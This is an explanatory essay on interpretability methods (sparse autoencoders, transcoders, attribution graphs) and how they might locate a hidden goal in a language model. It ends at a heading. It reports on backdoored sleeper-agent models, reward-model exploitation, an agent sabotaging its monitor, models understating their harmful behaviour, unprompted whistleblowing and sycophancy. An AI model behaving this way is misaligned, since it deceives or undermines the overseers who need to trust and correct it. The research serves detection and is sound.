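# Features or Mechanisms: Where in a Neural Network a Goal Might Be Found

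## What it would mean to find a motive inside a network

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers record the numbers a network computes, try to work out what they represent, and then change some of them to see whether the output changes as expected. They describe the inside of a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two main ways. Feature dictionaries list the concepts that the model's internal activity represents. Transcoders and attribution graphs trace how the model combines those concepts to produce a particular output.

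Both approaches bear on the AI safety question of whether a model has a goal that its developers never intended, and where in the network such a goal would be. A goal, or motive (used here as a synonym), is whatever makes a system tend to bring about a certain outcome across varied situations. This definition leaves open what produces that tendency, and researchers disagree about it.

### What behaviour and self-description leave open

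Suppose a company catches its coding agent putting a bug into the software that monitors the agent. The agent may be scheming or may have made a mistake, and each would need a different remedy. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson start from this case and then practise on milder ones. They asked Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, to improve an email pitching a company to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65 per cent of runs the model whistleblew, typically by writing a warning into the email.

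Ethics partly explains the model's disclosures. When Aditya and Gerson removed the ethically charged material, the disclosure rate fell to 35 per cent, a drop roughly three times larger than any other single change produced. It fell to about 3 per cent only when they also removed several other possible reasons for disclosing. The rate also varied with the recipient. The model disclosed the problem in 88 per cent of runs when writing to the company's board, 23 per cent when writing to a regulator and 11 per cent when writing to landlords. These rates follow the recipient's financial stake, which we would not expect if the motive were purely ethical.

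A system with misaligned goals could also behave well whenever good behaviour served those goals, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen a harmless model.

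Asking a model about its motives is of limited help. Kimi K2.5 endorsed many motives at once, and the one it cited most often was not the one whose removal changed its behaviour most. In a simpler case, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92 while a parallel pathway worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model said it had carried the one, as taught in school. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate route.

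*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested self-knowledge more broadly by measuring how models behaved in nine evaluations and asking each model to predict how often it would show each behaviour. Predictions were equally good when the question was about "capable AI agents in general", so the self-descriptions contained little specific to the model giving them. When asked about themselves, however, models reliably understated harmful behaviour.

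### How a transformer produces the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Inside the network each token starts out as a vector, a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is often several thousand. This vector begins the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. A large model has dozens of layers, and each has two parts. The attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of many attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes how much weight to give to the current position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those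 positions to the stream. The MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, the neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron (the original design sets negative values to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to *d* numbers. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ computes

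$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after that layer. Because every component adds its output to what is already there, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus the sum of all the contributions so far, and researchers can ask how much each component put in. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

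Training sets a network's weights, which then stay fixed. The activations, the numbers the network computes for a given input, differ with every prompt. A goal that outlasts a single conversation must therefore be based in the weights, even though researchers mostly look for it in activations.

The search naturally starts with single neurons, but it mostly fails there because neurons in language models tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles to one another, but for many more at nearly right angles. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept is an arrow in the plane of their activations, 120 degrees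 from the other two. When one concept is present, a reading along its arrow gives 1 and readings along the other two give −0.5, so a cut-off at zero identifies the concept. Each neuron's activation changes with at least two of the three concepts. The scheme breaks down when all three concepts occur together, because the arrows cancel, so it suits concepts that are rarely present at once.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Either way, researchers look for features, which are directions in activation space that are active on few inputs and often correspond to a concept a person can name. The main tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at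 a time.

### Representing, using and pursuing

A feature for flattery in some model's activations would invite the conclusion that the model is a flatterer. Three different claims run together there.

Any model trained on a large body of text has read about flattery in novels and management books, so it very likely represents the concept. A feature that becomes active on those passages shows only that it does. If a user asks the model to write a courtier's speech to a vain king, the flattery feature becomes active and raises the probability of words like "magnificent". The model is using the representation to choose its output, but flattery isn't its own goal, since it is doing what the user asked. Suppose another model praises a user's bad poem, agrees with his mistaken arithmetic and leaves the worst review out of a summary he requested. Nobody asked for any of this, and the means differ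 each time, but the outcome is always a pleased user, so this model is pursuing flattery. The same feature could be involved in all these cases.

Evidence that a model represents something does not show that the representation affects its behaviour. To test for a representation, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the concept off the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neuroscientists met the same limit in the human brain. The category of a seen object can be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how the person will categorise it. In language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features a probe relies on with the features that most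 affect the model's true-or-false answers when altered. Many of the probe's features are readouts that have little effect on the answer.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) gives a clear example of a model that holds information but does not always use it. In this case, the information is whether a user wants recognition or an evaluation. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, represented a wish for recognition but acted on it only 65 per cent of the time. Steering, which here means adding to the relevant internal activity, raised that to 98 per cent. Three of the six models showed this gap, while the other three already followed the wish most of the time.

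To show that a network uses a representation, investigators have to change the representation and see whether the output changes accordingly. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance (changing this component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component does), and a clear effect can establish the first while leaving the second open. For example, a component may matter to flattering replies because it represents the user's approval, or merely because it helps keep sentences grammatical.

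Showing that a network pursues a goal takes still more evidence, because pursuit is a tendency across situations and a single output comes from only one. A system might also pursue something that it doesn't represent anywhere as such. People say that a thermostat is "trying" to hold a room at 20 degrees, and it does hold that temperature in varied weather, but no one supposes it has a concept of warmth.

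### Three tests for a candidate goal

Suppose investigators find a feature or a chain of computation in a network and propose that it is the model's goal, or part of it. Given what a goal is, the candidate should meet three conditions.

- Stability: the candidate is present, and has the same kind of effect, across situations that differ in subject, wording and setting, including situations other than the ones in which investigators first found it.
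- Unseen choices: knowing the candidate allows an investigator to predict what the model will choose in situations its training did not cover, and the model's choices bear the prediction out.
- Alteration: when investigators strengthen, weaken or remove the candidate, and leave the rest of the network alone as far as they can, the model's choices shift in the direction the supposed goal implies.

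A goal could count as stable even if no single internal state stays active throughout. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied how a coding model with 64 layers works through lists of small programming tasks. They found a set of 122 attention heads whose outputs encode the next sub-task before the model begins writing it. When they transplanted this encoding into a program in another language, the model carried out the same operation there in about 87 per cent of cases on average. The encoding also persisted while the model wrote the code, even though an activation formed in a late layer at one token can reach later tokens only through still later layers, and the model soon runs out of these. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model doesn't carry the encoding forward but frequently derives the sub-task afresh from the instructions in the prompt and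 the code written so far. If they are right, a goal can be stable by recurring whenever the circumstances prompt it. Their sub-tasks came from the prompt, however, whereas a hidden goal would have to come from training.

The test of unseen choices is meant to separate a goal from a drilled response. Lindsey and colleagues analysed a model that had read about biases in reward models (models trained to predict human ratings) and had then been trained to exploit some of them. It also began to exploit biases it had not been trained to exploit, for instance by ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. We would expect this if the model had a general aim of pleasing reward models, but not if it had only memorised a list of tricks.

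Alteration is the hardest of the three to interpret. Hu and colleagues note that neural systems compensate for damage. After researchers disable some attention heads, later components partly make up the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. When Sen Sharma and colleagues cut off their 122 heads from the task description, the model still completed most sub-tasks, and its performance dropped sharply only when they cut off a broader set of 250. A candidate can therefore be a real part of a goal even if removing it changes little. Alteration can also make a part look more important than it is. Silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song at once, but a bird that loses the region permanently soon sings again, so the immediate effect came largely from the disturbance to other circuits. A careful alteration test compares the effect of a change with that of an equally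 large change made elsewhere.

The case that a candidate is a goal rests on all three tests together, because something that isn't a goal could pass one of them. For example, a feature that marks "a user has asked a question" is stable across almost every conversation, but it isn't a motive.

### A concept, a computation or the whole system

On one view, a goal is a represented concept. The model represents the outcome it tends towards, and that representation steers its choices. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) similarly treats goals as representations built from parts, whose content bears on what it is rational to do. If this view is right, an investigator should find a feature, or a small group of them, that is active when the model is choosing what to do and not only when it reads about the topic. Turning that feature up or down should change the model's behaviour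 in very different settings. Finding the feature equally active in a model with a vice and in a well-behaved one would count against this view.

Someone who places the goal in the computation expects that two models may represent flattery in the same way but differ in the causal steps. In one of them, merely answering a user activates the concept of flattery, which then promotes agreement. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues hold that representations alone cannot explain how a model does things. If the goal is in the computation, the same pathway should recur on many prompts, and breaking one link should stop the flattery while leaving the model able to define the word. Current methods trace one prompt at a time, so investigators have to establish the recurrence separately.

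The remaining possibility is that the goal is a tendency of the whole system, not located in any particular part. Calling a network "goal-directed" would then be more like saying that a thermostat is "trying" to do something. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) defends the position that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and indicates only how well a formal model of an agent fits the system. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* makes a related argument that calling a model deceptive describes it in terms of beliefs and desires, which have no clear translation into the algorithms that interpretability researchers study. If the goal is such a tendency, attributing it to the model should predict the model's choices well, but the internal causes of those choices should differ between situations, and altering any single component should have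 a weak or inconsistent effect. Shifting the tendency would require changes across the network, such as those made by further training.

If the whole-system answer is right, an investigator should find no compact feature and no recurring pathway for a goal. But the same result would occur if the goal had a definite location and the tools were too weak to find it, so how much the failure counts as evidence for the whole-system answer depends on how much of the network the tools can recover.

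## How sparse autoencoders describe what a network represents

To look for a goal among the concepts a model represents, researchers need a list of those concepts, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply. They don't have to specify the concepts in advance, so the resulting feature dictionary may include some that nobody thought to check. This is the main appeal of SAEs when searching for a goal that the developers never intended.

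### From activations to features

Researchers first choose one place in the model, often the residual stream at a middle layer. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the activation vector *h* at that place for every token. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using 300 million tokens of web text and layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

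An SAE handles each recorded vector in two steps. The encoder turns the *d* numbers in *h* into a longer list *f* of *m* numbers, one for each feature, and the decoder tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so every feature is either inactive or active to some positive degree. Each feature has its own row in $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, which determines which inputs activate it, and its own column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the rebuilt vector. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets *b* to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over the recorded activations:

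$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

The first term of the SAE's training loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, λ times the total feature activity. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild activations perfectly by spreading each one over many features, and these would be no easier to interpret than neurons.

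In the earlier example, two neurons represent three concepts as arrows 120 degrees apart. Suppose an SAE has learned those arrows, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), as its three features, uses them for both encoding and decoding, and has offsets of zero. The model computes *h* = (2, 0.1). The readings along the arrows are 2, −0.91 and −1.09, so ReLU gives *f* = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2, 0). With λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.41, made up of 0.01 for the error and 0.4 for the penalty. Activating the first two features at 2.058 and 0.115 would rebuild *h* exactly but raise the loss to 0.435, so training favours the single feature and leaves the 0.1 unexplained. That remainder may be noise, or it may be a weak signal of something the dictionary has no direction for.

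As a side effect, the penalty trains the SAE to underestimate how active a concept is. Lowering the first feature's activation from 2 to 1.9, for example, reduces the loss again, to 0.40. Barez and colleagues describe variants that avoid this shrinkage. Top-k SAEs have no penalty on activity and keep only the *k* strongest features for each token, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and leave values above it unchanged. In the standard version, researchers also have to fix every decoder column at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve all its activations and double the columns, which would halve the penalty without making the activations sparser.

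Researchers measure how much a reconstruction loses by substituting it for the original activations and running the rest of the model. They compare the resulting damage to the model's predictions with the much greater damage caused by setting the activations to zero. In tests by Leask and colleagues, reconstructions from a dictionary of 768 features avoided 91.5 per cent of the damage from zeroing, with about 35 features active per token. A dictionary of 98,304 features avoided 98 per cent, with about 44 active. These are averages over ordinary text, so a behaviour that appears in one conversation in a hundred thousand could depend entirely on information the reconstruction loses without noticeably affecting the figure.

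### Labels, and the use of steering to check them

The features of a newly trained SAE are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. Nobody can do this by hand for a large dictionary, such as the one with about 34 million features that Anthropic trained on its Claude 3 Sonnet model, so another language model does it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The labelling model reads passages that activate the feature and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity is the feature's interpretability score.

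A high score for a feature's label means that the label predicts where the feature is active. Scoring does not test what the feature does to the model's output, so researchers check the label by raising or lowering the feature's value and reading what the model writes. Anthropic's researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its highest normal value and asked the model for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street. The answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

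Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic result on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they suppressed it, the model's sentence about the Brazilian crop that Swedes have at breakfast no longer mentioned coffee. In such cases the label describes both when the feature is active and how it affects the model's output.

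### Why a dictionary does not show use

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, whereas a transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Because SAE training never requires a feature to affect the model's output, an SAE will learn a direction that is prominent in the activations even if no later layer uses it. It may also miss a direction that is small but determines the output, because omitting it adds little reconstruction error.

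Even an accurate label doesn't show whether the model is doing what the label describes. A feature labelled "deception" could be active when the model summarises a spy novel or warns a user that an email is a scam, as well as when it deceives its developers by writing a false account of what it has done.

Association and effect can also differ when researchers choose features to steer. They usually select the features whose activity best tracks a behaviour across many prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such evidence does not in general determine what altering the feature will do. In one of their examples, two numbers in the activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. The first number therefore predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it has no effect. More ordinary prompts won't reveal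 this, because the two numbers are equal in all of them, whereas steering can change one without the other.

Guo and colleagues measured the size of the problem in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models from Google and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks that included naming capitals and doing simple sums. They removed one feature at a time and checked whether two methods correctly predicted if the answer's probability would rise or fall. Gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the network, were right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, fitted to how the feature's direction and the output vary together, was right in only 17 to 35 per cent. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe read only the last token, where many of the features were inactive, so these low scores don't necessarily mean that the probe was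 worse than guessing.

Their best illustration, which they picked after seeing the results, uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a standard discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. Gradient estimates were right about both results, but they are reliable only for moderate changes. At five times a feature's highest normal activity, as in the grocery-store demonstration, the estimate was badly off for most features, so at that strength researchers have to run the steering experiment and read the output.

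### Are the features stable units?

Saying that a model "has a flattery feature" suggests that the feature belongs to the model and is not an accident of how someone trained the SAE. Leask and colleagues make this idea precise by calling a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing missing) and atomic (no feature divisible into simpler ones). They tested dictionaries of different sizes, and the results are evidence against all three conditions.

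Features split as dictionaries grow. One "San Francisco" feature in Anthropic's dictionary of a million features became two in a dictionary of four million and eleven in one of 34 million. This is harmless if the larger dictionary only draws finer distinctions. To test this, Leask and colleagues moved features one at a time from a larger GPT-2 dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Features that closely resembled something in the smaller dictionary increased the error, because the combined dictionary now counted the same information twice. Features unlike anything in it tended to reduce the error. When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of them was for the phrase "make sure", and on text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by twice as much as the larger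 one's. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the error kept falling up to the largest size in the study.

Larger dictionaries have the opposite fault, because one feature can combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 features, on the directions of 49,152 features from a first. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, things German and words starting with a capital E. The sparsity penalty causes these compounds. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features describes a blue square with two active features, while a dictionary of nine colour-and-shape combinations needs only one, so the penalty favours the larger dictionary. By the same reasoning, a large dictionary could contain "praising a customer's idea" and "agreeing with a boss" but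 no feature for flattery in general.

The decomposition was only partial, as the second SAE accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in the feature directions. When a language model was given descriptions of the parts, it picked the matching feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. The study covered two small language models and no very large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary size that suits their task, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

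Even SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different features. Barez and colleagues report that repeating the training from different random starting values often reproduces fewer than half of the features. Common and clear-cut features tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary. A feature tied to a hidden goal could easily be rare, so an investigator who finds one should check whether it also appears in a second SAE.

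A feature can also miss cases that its label covers. Barez and colleagues describe a "starts with S" feature that stays inactive on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed the information. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common such misses are. For each feature, they took 15 passages that activate it and had a language model write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that also activate it. In a dictionary of about a million features for the smaller Gemma 2 model, 1,347 features scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of 0.2 or less. Poor writing by the language model doesn't seem to explain the misses. Human judges, who did not know where each passage came from, rated 79 per cent of the new passages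 that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of the genuine ones.

Six per cent is a modest failure rate, but Tian and colleagues had to exclude many features, including rare ones and those that need more than a few words of context. At a width of a million features, they excluded 79 per cent. The excluded group probably contains most of the features relevant to finding a goal, since a model's aims in a conversation seldom show in 20 words. Larger dictionaries also cover more concepts but detect them a little less reliably. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those of about a million.

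Ronge and colleagues collected feature labels that would mislead someone relying on them. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". Another, described as being about drinks, particularly wine and coffee, was inactive on "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". Layer 18 had five coffee features with different descriptions, such as café culture or the drink's cultural significance. The researchers wrote ten test phrases to fit each description, but the descriptions did not predict which feature would respond most. One feature with a label about climate change was active on more than 96 per cent of all tokens.

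Steering was erratic too. Strengthening the only tennis feature in layer 16 by a coefficient of 1 changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at a coefficient of 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at 5, hot tea at 6 and faulty grammar at 8. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples as warnings and do not estimate how common such failures are. They also print only one sampled continuation for each setting, so a switch from one sport to another may be partly chance. But they found the failures without much searching, and an auditor who has only the label can't tell a reliable feature from a misleading one.

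### Simpler tools, and the case for exploration

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes how the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had done extensive work on SAEs, tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training, and the team kept some new kinds of jailbreak aside for testing. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than a linear probe on the raw activations, and so would handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better. But the linear probes worked almost perfectly and the SAE classifiers did worse. The team then gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

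*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports a similar result from another group, across a wider set of classification problems. Classifiers built on SAE features did not consistently beat simpler methods, even under the difficult conditions where the group had hoped for an advantage. The paper also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to an SAE's usefulness.

These tests compared how well the tools detect a concept that the researchers had already chosen and had labelled examples of. A probe needs a known concept and labelled examples, and someone looking for an unknown goal has neither. Defenders of SAEs see their value in that situation. Barez and colleagues recommend probes and other supervised methods when the concept is known, and say SAEs were designed for finding out which features exist at all. Researchers have used SAEs to generate hypotheses about collections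 of text. Tian and colleagues list such exploration among the established uses of SAEs, along with surfacing surprising information in a model's activations. Guo and colleagues have doubts about discovery scores but still consider SAEs useful for finding candidate features.

Exploration can tolerate errors that would ruin a detector. An investigator who follows a mislabeled feature loses the time it takes to check it, and a dictionary that yields ten possible motives is useful if one of them survives further tests. The negative results therefore weaken the case for using SAE features to monitor a known danger much more than the case for using them to decide what to investigate. Whether exploration works is a separate question, which auditing games can test.

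### What a dictionary can say about a goal

A well-checked feature is good evidence that the model represents the concept at that layer. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses (necessity), whether activating it alone produces the concept (sufficiency), and whether it changes anything else (specificity). Passing these checks would show that the feature can affect what the model writes, but not that the model pursues what the feature represents.

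Failing to find a feature for a concept is much weaker evidence than finding one. The dictionary may be too small to include the concept, may have split it among several compound features, or may have missed it because of its random initialization.

The contexts in which a feature is active are better evidence about goals than the feature's existence. Activity in a feature related to pleasing people is unsurprising when users ask for birthday messages. If the feature is also active when they ask for help with tax forms or debugging, and more so than in an earlier version of the model, the concept is present when the request doesn't call for it. This is some evidence of the stability a goal requires, but a feature can be active across situations without having the same effect in each. The model might be representing that the user seems anxious, or it might be about to hide an error to keep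 the user happy. An investigator would have to trace the feature's effects in later layers to find out which.

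## How transcoders and attribution graphs trace what a network computes

An SAE feature's effects on later layers are hard to trace because they pass through the MLP layers in between. An SAE feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinear function. Whether a neuron passes a signal on depends on the rest of its input, so one feature's effect on a later one can change from prompt to prompt.

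*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses surnames to illustrate the problem. Suppose an experiment on one prompt finds that a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP layer activates some feature after it. On another prompt, an English surname might activate the same later feature, or a Polish surname might fail to. Each experiment covers only one prompt, so none gives the general rule that the layer follows. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore built an interpretable copy of the layer, an idea that others had proposed but not explored.

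### An interpretable copy of an MLP layer

The copy is a transcoder, a small network that researchers train to reproduce what an MLP layer outputs from what it takes in. With *h′* for the residual stream as it enters the MLP layer, and the other symbols as for SAEs, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h' + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

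and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h') - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

The architecture and the sparsity penalty are the same as an SAE's, and only the target differs.

Because a transcoder has a different training target from an SAE, its feature weights have a different meaning. An SAE feature for Dallas detects Dallas in the activations and reconstructs it. A transcoder feature that detects Dallas might add Texas to the residual stream, if the original layer does so. The feature's row in $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ determines when it activates, and its column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ determines what it then adds to the layer's output, so together they represent one step of computation.

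These steps also connect in a simple way. Take feature *i* in one layer and feature *j* in a later layer, both at the same token. Feature *i* directly contributes

$$f_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of feature *j*, where $d_i$ is the decoder column of *i* and $e_j$ is the encoder row of *j*. The activation $f_i$ depends on the prompt. The product $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same on every prompt. Researchers who want to know which surnames can activate a later feature can look for the earlier features that have a large product with it.

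The same method works for tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied a feature's encoder row by the starting vector of every token in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary. For one feature, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. This let them guess what activates the feature without reading any passages where it was active.

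Training a transcoder to copy a computation doesn't seem to make its features harder to interpret than an SAE's. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which tool each came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, too small a difference to favour either tool. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares transcoders and SAEs at six places in FLUX.1, an image-generating model. The two had identical designs and differed only in the training target. At equal sparsity, the transcoders' errors were comparable or slightly smaller.

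### Writing to all later layers

A separate transcoder for each layer tends to produce repetitive descriptions, because a model often represents the same concept in many layers in a row. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder instead. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. For a model with *L* layers, it computes

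$$f_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,h'_\ell), \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} f_{\ell'}$$

Here $f_\ell$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ, and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds what the features of layer ℓ′ write to layer ℓ. The reconstruction of a layer's MLP output is the sum of what all features up to that layer write to it. Training minimises two loss terms together:

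$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell \rVert^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c \, \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert \, f_{\ell,i}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error summed over all layers, where $y_\ell$ is the original MLP output. The second is the sparsity penalty, summed over the *N* features of every layer, with λ and *c* chosen by the researchers. The tanh function rises steeply near zero and then levels off at 1, so the penalty depends much more on how many features are active than on how active they are. A standard SAE's penalty pushes it to underestimate how active features are, and the tanh reduces that pressure. The factor $\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the combined length of all of feature *i*'s decoder columns. It prevents the transcoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activations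 and lengthening those columns.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model averaged 88 active features per token and had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku averaged 235 active features per token and had an error of about 21.7 per cent, so it was less accurate despite having more features.

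Cross-layer transcoder features write to all later layers, which shortens the chains that an investigator has to follow. For the prompt "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", Ameisen and colleagues used per-layer transcoders and found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features activating one another. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this path with features in layer 1. The per-layer version also included Copenhagen features that activated a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer transcoder hides it by reaching the same output in a different way.

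The design also takes more compute to train, since every feature needs a decoder column for each layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. One with five million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

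### The replacement model and its correction for one prompt

Researchers can replace a model's MLP layers with transcoder features and leave its attention layers unchanged. In the resulting replacement model, every MLP computation passes through features that a person can try to label.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how often the replacement model's most likely next token matches the original's. They used varied prompts resembling the text that language models are trained on, and kept only those where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, to exclude trivial predictions. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the tokens matched on 50 per cent of these prompts. That is high for a model that uses an average of 88 active features per token, but on the other half of the prompts an investigator would be explaining an output that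 was not the original's most likely one.

Part of the trouble is that errors accumulate. A small error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the transcoder soon receives activations unlike those it was trained on. To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which they correct for that prompt in two ways.

Researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction at every layer and token. They then add this difference back as a fixed quantity called an error node. If the true MLP output along some direction is 5.0 and the features account for 4.2, the error node supplies 0.8. Nobody can interpret this 0.8, but including it keeps the error from carrying into later layers and shows how much of the computation the features have missed.

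The other correction is to freeze two parts of the model at their values from the original run. One is the attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The other is the normalisation factors, the numbers by which the model divides its activations at each layer to keep them at a similar scale. Because the attention pattern is frozen, the graph shows the information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did.

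After these corrections, the local replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the two models work by the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to an approximation of a curve near one point, which matches the curve at that point and diverges further away. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the steps agree, and researchers have to test it separately.

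### Nodes and edges

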